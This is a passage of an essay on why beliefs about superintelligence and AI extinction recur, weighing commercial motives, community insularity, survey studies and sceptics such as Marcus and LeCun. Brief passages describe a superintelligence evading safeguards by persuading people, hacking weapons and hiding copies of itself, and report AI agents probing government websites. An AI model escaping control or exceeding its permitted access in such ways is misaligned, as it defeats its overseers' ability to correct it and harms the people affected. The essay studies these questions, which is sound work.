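O'Sullivan applies this to superintelligence. He thinks the repeated forecast that human-level AI is a couple of decades away helps justify huge investments. He also thinks warnings of extinction make AI companies look like humanity's indispensable guardians and draw attention away from the harm these companies do now, such as surveillance of workers. He acknowledges that the theorists of superintelligence helped clarify questions of control and long-term risk.

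Money can't explain the early waves, because Butler and Turing had nothing to sell. It explains the recent ones much better, but companies don't benefit equally from every claim about superintelligence. Promising an astonishing new model attracts investors, while warning that it may kill people also attracts regulators. A former OpenAI researcher said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. If that is typical, commercial interest distorts the timing claim more than the catastrophe claim. But the article also says that companies can profit from fear by presenting themselves as the responsible ones who must build the technology first.

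Promising superintelligence can also make it more likely to arrive, if investors believe the promise and put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Even if the expectation began as a sales pitch, we could then no longer judge from its origin whether it was wrong.

### Which explanation predicts the timing?

The plainest explanation is that people return to the question when AI improves, because they have new reasons to. We can compare all these explanations with the dates:

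| Wave | Shortly before | Community | Commercial money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Darwin's theory of evolution | None | None |
| Turing, 1951 | The first stored-program computers | A few researchers | Very little |
| Wiener and Good, 1960–65 | A draughts program that improved with practice | A few researchers | Little |
| Vinge and the extropians, 1990s | Disappointment in AI, but rapid growth in computing and the internet | Mailing lists | Little |
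| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | No major breakthrough in AI | Blogs and a small institute | Little |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Neural networks' success at recognising images in 2012 | Institutes in Oxford and Berkeley | Growing |
| Public statements, 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Careers, grants and forums | Billions of dollars |
| 2025–26 | AI agents that complete long tasks | As in 2023, but larger | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

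Five of the eight waves followed an advance in computing or AI within about two years, but this is weak evidence of a link. If a notable advance occurs every five years, 40% of randomly chosen dates will fall within two years after one, and the chance that at least five out of eight will is about one in six. Someone also has to decide what counts as a wave or an advance, and can easily choose the ones that match.

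The size of the audience is more informative, because the three waves that reached the general public all followed striking progress in AI. The extropians and the 2008 debate followed no great advance, and few people noticed either. So it seems that small communities preserve the argument, and advances in AI give everyone else a reason to listen. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, fits this pattern. It existed before AI became impressive, and the number of applicants then grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

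Investment fits the most recent waves of belief about as well as progress in AI does, because investors responded to the same advances. To separate their effects, we would need a period in which AI improved but investment fell, or the reverse.

### What LessWrong discussed before and after ChatGPT

A study of LessWrong avoids some of the trouble with choosing dates. It classified 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from the years before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Two kinds of discussion emerged from a close reading of a small sample. "Abstract" posts concern future disasters, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, and usually rely on philosophical reasoning. "Tangible" posts concern the misuse of existing systems, for instance to write malware, and usually rely on evidence.

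The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind and used a language model to measure which set each post resembled more. When they checked 40 posts by hand, the program's labels matched the human consensus on 85% of them, slightly more often than the human coders agreed with one another.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% afterwards. When the researchers left out posts that were hard for the program to classify, they still found a moderate shift. GPT-4's release in March 2023 had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant under the strictest standard. Most authors wrote posts of both kinds, which suggests the community had not simply split into two camps, but this was no longer true of most authors when the researchers counted only the most clear-cut posts.

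This is evidence against the idea that believers repeat the same doctrine whatever happens, since their discussion changed with events. But the shift may be smaller than it looks. One of the example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, so a post about superintelligence written after ChatGPT's release might have counted as tangible partly because it used the name. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of new members or the collapse of FTX.

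It also measures shares of the discussion, not how much people wrote. If the number of posts had doubled from 300 to 600, the abstract ones would have risen from about 215 to 363, even though their share fell. Interest in superintelligence could therefore have grown a great deal while appearing to decline.

### When an origin counts against a belief

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was a poor reason to believe in the ring, but other chemists later found good ones. Similarly, the intelligence explosion could happen even if everyone who expects it is drawn to the idea by an unmet religious need.

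But the origin of a belief matters when we use it as evidence. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may be right, but we learn nothing from it because it would show 20 degrees at any temperature. Likewise, if people would have come to a belief whether or not it was true, we learn nothing about its truth from their believing it.

Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and then learn that most specialists accept it. You assume that they are six times as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false, so you raise your estimate to 40%. Then you discover that people mostly enter the field because they already believe the claim, and that their agreement is only 1.2 times as likely if it is true. Your estimate should fall to about 12%. It shouldn't fall below the 10% you started with, because you have only learned that the specialists' agreement was weak evidence for the claim,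 not that there is evidence against it.

This selection effect is probably strong in AI safety. People who aren't worried about catastrophe seldom make a career of preventing it, so we shouldn't be surprised or much impressed that those who do are worried. Hinton's and Bengio's alarm is more informative, because they expressed it publicly late in their careers, after decades of developing neural networks. For the same reason, it would be informative if an AI safety researcher studied the evidence for years and then concluded that there was little danger.

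The test can also give different results for different claims. Beliefs about timing have responded to events. The *AI 2027* forecasters, for example, moved their dates later and then earlier as results came in. Whether beliefs about catastrophe respond to events is less clear, since many people have kept the same view through very different kinds of AI. If a person would have given the same estimate of the danger whatever experiments on models had found, we should ignore that estimate and look at their arguments.

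Arguments and experiments that we can check for ourselves are no weaker because of who produced them, but we may still see a biased selection of them. If a hundred people look for reasons to worry and only five look for reasons not to, the first group will probably find more good arguments even if the danger is small.

### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics' beliefs have social origins too. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that the people who dismissed the danger tended to work in AI. They knew the technology and could point out that it was barely able to guide a robot through a door. But they also had careers and reputations to protect, in a field where grand promises had repeatedly ended in embarrassment. Most of them would probably have dismissed superintelligence in 2015 even if it had been 15 years away, so their confidence was weak evidence that it was further off.

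Critical scholars also have their own institutions. Ahmed and colleagues published their study in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in their mainstream publications. A special issue organised around that view will probably attract authors who share it, just as a conference on existential risk attracts people who fear extinction, but this doesn't make either group wrong.

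Sceptical arguments also return in much the same form. Boing Boing (2016) recommended Cegłowski's talk two months after he gave it, and the site's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it again almost ten years later. In the talk, Cegłowski says that AI risk is completely inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology". The 2026 article leaves out that qualification, which matters because researchers now run experiments on AI deception and sabotage, though not on superintelligence.

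Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in two rival communities, AI safety and AI ethics, work with each other. Ethics researchers study present harms such as biased software, and many consider the concern about extinction a distraction. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture, and looked at who wrote papers together. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics specialists.

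Ethics specialists also made up a smaller share of authors with at least two papers, at 22% compared with 27% for safety specialists. Allowing for that difference, the ethics researchers kept to themselves slightly more. But the data may understate how closed the safety community is, because they exclude forum posts and papers that never went through peer review, where much of its work appears. The "safety" group also includes people who study ordinary reliability and may never think about superintelligence.

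### The debate about insularity

By 2026, people who cared about AI safety were also debating whether the field was too closed. Transformer, a publication whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, describes funders and researchers working in the same few buildings and often living with or dating one another. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or put papers online without peer review. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked people outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

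They have a reasonable case for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in machine learning is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can't wait for a slow journal. But this reason depends on their being right about the timing, and if they are wrong, skipping peer review may remove one way of finding out.

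Insularity also makes agreement less informative. Suppose 50 researchers each estimate the chance of catastrophe, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 because they read the same posts and learned from the same mentors. Their average is only about as reliable as the average of three independent estimates. The same calculation applies to 50 sceptics who learned from one another to dismiss the idea.

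Some of the criticism comes from people who know the field well and have long experience of these circles. Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology whose ideas influenced the extropians, complains that researchers have mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities. He thinks they assume, without examining the assumption, that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal, even though AI systems did not evolve by struggling to survive and reproduce.

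*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct in response. Researchers would have to share their materials publicly, document their work, and disclose how they had tried to break their own systems, so that outsiders could check their work. This should make individual mistakes easier to find. It wouldn't do much about which questions people choose to study, because a field can be open about its experiments and still run only the ones its members and funders find interesting. Funders could partly address this by paying people who doubt the catastrophe claim to design some of the experiments.

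## Why sceptics keep restating their position

A critic who repeats his position after every new model isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence, because the new model may not bear on his claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, published an article titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In August 2025 he called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he disputed that it was AGI, as Expansión reported.

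### What Marcus and LeCun have kept and given up

Since at least 2018, Marcus has argued that neural networks alone won't produce general intelligence, and that researchers will have to combine them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In July 2025 he said that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated this position, since they did better when they could write and run code. He had recommended such hybrids for years, so he didn't invent this defence afterwards. But it narrows the claim in his 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Most readers at the time would have taken the article to mean that progress was about to slow down, which didn't happen. If the claim covers only networks without tools, the latest models can hardly count against it, because they all use tools.

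Marcus has also made claims that could clearly be proved wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 suggest that AI may be close to the latter, although checking its own proofs is easier than converting everyone else's.

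In December 2024 Marcus agreed on a second bet with Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. It ends in 2027 and lists ten tasks. It keeps four of the old tasks and adds some much harder ones, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The 2022 list still stands and Brundage accepted the new terms, although adding harder tasks looks like moving the goalposts. If AI manages eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus should want that bet if he thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short, so taking it commits him to much less scepticism than he expresses in his articles.

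LeCun's main claim is that large language models are the wrong method for reaching human-level AI. He called them an "off-ramp" on the highway to it in February 2023, and Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still held this view. One of his examples, given on the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022, was that a language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models were soon answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun kept the general claim, and he can reply that a right answer doesn't prove that a model understands the physical world.

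LeCun's objection is to the kind of system rather than the timing. In October 2024 he said that a different kind, which learns how the physical world works, might reach human level in about ten years, close to Lifland's median date of 2035.

He has separate reasons for rejecting the catastrophe claim. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI would have no urge to dominate, because that urge comes from evolution. In the 2024 podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he added that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also said that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, whose opposing views they compared with his, likened permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need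 extremely complex software to run for a century without a single bug.

A better language model doesn't refute any of LeCun's reasons. One company staying years ahead of its rivals would count against his last reason, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the leader was at most two months ahead of its American rivals at the end of 2025.

### When it is fair to move the goalposts

Proponents of the timing claim often blame the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. For example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Garry Kasparov, he said he now realised that chess didn't require thought.

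His change of mind was reasonable. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing else, which showed that he had been wrong about chess. Duhem's problem hardly arose, because anyone could look inside the machine to see which assumption to give up.

Changing the standard merely because a machine has met it is less reasonable. Suppose a critic says before a test that a program without general intelligence has a 5% chance of passing, and a program with it has an 80% chance. A pass should then multiply the critic's odds that the program is generally intelligent by 16. If the critic decides afterwards that a program without general intelligence also had an 80% chance, the pass no longer changes those odds. The critic needs a reason for the new figure other than the pass itself, such as evidence that the answers had leaked into the training data.

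Critics who wrongly judged that chess, Go and university examinations required general intelligence should also become less confident about their next such judgment, because they probably aren't good at recognising which tasks require it. The same record should make proponents cautious about treating success on the next benchmark as proof of general intelligence.

Sceptics also restate their position because the argument they are answering has changed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) begins its summary of the case for catastrophe with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The lesson is that people can't specify exactly what they want. Language models made this seem less worrying, since they usually understand what a request means. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that an AI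 with unintended preferences could understand our wishes perfectly well and not care about them. A sceptic who answered the first argument in 2015 therefore needed a new answer in 2025.

### Have the sceptics heard the argument?

People who worry about AI often think sceptics disagree because they don't know the arguments. Field tested this in his survey of 111 experts by asking how well they knew certain terms. He found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

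Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. These researchers knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could likewise attribute their views to unfamiliarity.

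Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned each person a short passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk, and asked for their opinions before and after. The passages had no statistically significant effect. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading the argument should have changed more minds. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached this stage, so the experiment may have missed an effect.

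A longer introduction had more effect at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the event. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed a survey both before and after, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

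The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
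| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, so that row tells us little. The general pattern fits what we would expect if people who know a subject have already taken its main arguments into account. They may repeat their opinion after another book because it told them little that was new, even if this looks stubborn. Familiarity with the subject did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the event, which is further evidence that sceptics aren't simply uninformed.

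Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift, which they got by comparing the rate of rises that best fitted their data with an even split between rises and falls. Averaging over all possible rates instead gives about 590 to 1. That is still strong evidence that the answers rose, but not evidence of why. There was no control group, Soares was the speaker as well as a co-author, and people may have felt pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The audience was also unusual, with a median answer of about 50% before he spoke. In June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto, and that audience moved a few points towards the sceptics.

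### Do they have different values?

Differences in values seem to explain little of the disagreement between sceptics who know the arguments and people who accept them. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then compared the reasoning in more than 9,000 opposing pairs. Only 11% of the root disagreements were about values, although values made up about 17% of the premises. Most were about what causes what, or about what will happen. By comparison, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements over whether AI companions are good for people.

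People often leave their values unstated, and the language models had to infer more than 40% of the premises about values. But the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which failed to bring its participants much closer together, also traced their dispute mainly to different expectations about AI. This helps explain why sceptics restate their position so often. Neither they nor their opponents can learn from today's models alone whether a causal claim about superintelligence is true.

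Psychology may also play a part. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list several barriers that stop the public from engaging with warnings of extinction. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. This seems plausible for people who have barely thought about AI, but it doesn't explain LeCun well, since he spent his career on technology that improved exponentially. We also can't infer from these barriers whether the warnings are true, because the same barriers would make people ignore a false alarm.

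### Refusing an argument you can't refute

Many sceptics reject the case for catastrophe without being able to say exactly where it goes wrong. The best defence of this comes from Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 33%. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, published in 2013 and reposted in 2019, he discusses a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of believing valid arguments. Alexander thinks most people are better off without that skill, because if they had it, a clever politician, swindler or terrorist recruiter could talk them into anything. They protect themselves by refusing to accept any conclusion that sounds weird.

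Cegłowski took his crank histories example from this essay. Alexander ignores all the arguments in that field, because the false ones sound as good to him as the true ones, and accepts what professors of archaeology say. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until somebody has repeated and reviewed them, because so many studies turn out to be wrong.

This is a good rule for someone who knows little about AI, but it doesn't justify putting the risk near zero. Under Alexander's rule, such a person should defer to the experts, who are divided. Someone who defers to the median AI researcher would put the risk at about 5%, which is high enough to worry about. The rule also covers only how persuasive an argument sounds, so it is no reason to ignore experiments on models or measurements of their progress. It doesn't apply to Marcus or LeCun, who know the field well enough to judge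 the arguments for themselves.

Alexander points out that the rule has a drawback. People who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they will notice when something everyone believes is wrong. A society probably needs a few such people, and needs everyone else to be slow to accept their conclusions.

The economist Tyler Cowen took a stronger line in March 2023. In a passage quoted in Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and told readers not to be drawn into arguing about the details. Alexander accused him of reasoning that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. Cowen is right that we can imagine disasters that are unlikely, but our uncertainty about AI doesn't show that this is one of them. Readers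 who refuse to look at the details can't decide between Alexander's 33% and a much smaller number.

### Three arguments that new models leave untouched

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three objections popular in newspapers and interviews. None depends much on what the latest model can do, so critics can easily repeat them after each release. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

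The most common argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial as calling such talk "fearmongering" and contrasting it with serious discussion of "actual risks". Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the argument. Investment in AI did rise along with fears of extinction, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

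Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some read news headlines about AI destroying humanity, some read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about problems such as bias and misinformation. In one of the three experiments, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a later, larger experiment didn't reproduce this.

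These results concern the opinions of people who have just read a few headlines. O'Sullivan's argument is about governments, which have limited staff and money. He argues that political effort in America, Britain and the European Union has focused on speculative future systems. To test that, researchers would have to track budgets and laws. Even if he is right that these systems distract governments from other problems, they could still be dangerous.

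The second objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so we should deal with those failings instead of worrying about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if carelessness includes every possible mistake, the objection is true but useless, because building a superintelligence that kills everyone would also count as carelessness. Preventing that mistake requires studying how it might happen.

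The third is that people will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "straightforward: don't build one". Others have argued that an AI would have reason to keep us alive, because it would need humans to supply it with chips and electricity until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. Their reply is weaker than it looks, because they define superintelligence as far exceeding humans at nearly everything and then infer that it could defeat any safeguard. An AI that was very good at planning could still lack a way to keep power stations running without people.

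They are more persuasive when they doubt that people would stop beforehand. People would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before finishing it and then agree not to build it, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed. The objection that people could stop in time has since become somewhat stronger. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites, so a company can evidently notice a problem and stop. But OpenAI stopped on its own and intended to resume, which is much easier than getting every competitor to stop for good.

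### Who benefits from doubt?

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines self-interest as a motive for scepticism in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). He distinguishes sceptics who want to understand the subject from those who express doubt for some other purpose. His main precedent is the tobacco industry, which avoided regulation for decades by insisting that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. AI companies could do the same if superintelligence became profitable and governments threatened to restrict it. He also suspects that some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding after earlier promises failed.

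In 2018 Baum found only hints that scepticism about superintelligence was being used as a political tool, as the tobacco industry had used doubt about the harms of smoking. He thought most of the scepticism was honest. Events since then fit the tobacco comparison poorly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, whereas tobacco executives did not volunteer warnings about cigarettes.

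Some sceptics have a financial interest in the debate. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he stands to gain if investors agree with him that these models are a dead end. But he had held that opinion for years before founding the company.

Baum wrote a second paper about countering misinformation on superintelligence. In his institute's *October Newsletter*, he says the paper focuses on stopping misinformation from spreading, because false beliefs are hard to correct afterwards. This approach makes sense for a plainly false claim, such as a made-up quotation, but not for doubts about the catastrophe claim, because nobody yet knows whether those doubts are mistaken.

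### People who changed their minds

Some sceptics do change their position. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the idea of AI causing extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" In 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues note, he said that AI did pose an existential risk. But he was thinking mainly of people misusing it, so he may still believe that humans would notice a rogue machine and turn it off.

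When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. The abilities of the newest language models had impressed him. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn in a better way than brains do, because thousands of copies can share whatever any one of them learns.

Hofstadter's view changed further and faster. In June 2022 he published an article in *The Economist* in which GPT-3 gave absurd answers to nonsensical questions, and he called the program clueless. About a year later, he told an interviewer that AI's progress had shaken his beliefs and that he feared it would soon eclipse humanity. By then he had seen much better models, and unlike in 1996, he didn't conclude that the tasks they performed had never required thought.

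People have also become less convinced. Alexander Turner, who had helped prove the theorems about power-seeking, argued in the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that results about perfect planners are weak evidence about the systems that training produces. New government attention to the danger also reassured some of the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

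These cases are too few to show how often people change their minds, but they suggest what persuades them. Hinton and Hofstadter became more worried after seeing what new models could do, which is evidence about how soon superintelligent AI might arrive. Turner found a flaw in an argument about the goals AI systems would have, and a more capable model would not have fixed it. LeCun already expects human-level AI within a decade or so, through a different approach. To change his mind about catastrophe, proponents would have to show him that the safeguards he is counting on don't work.
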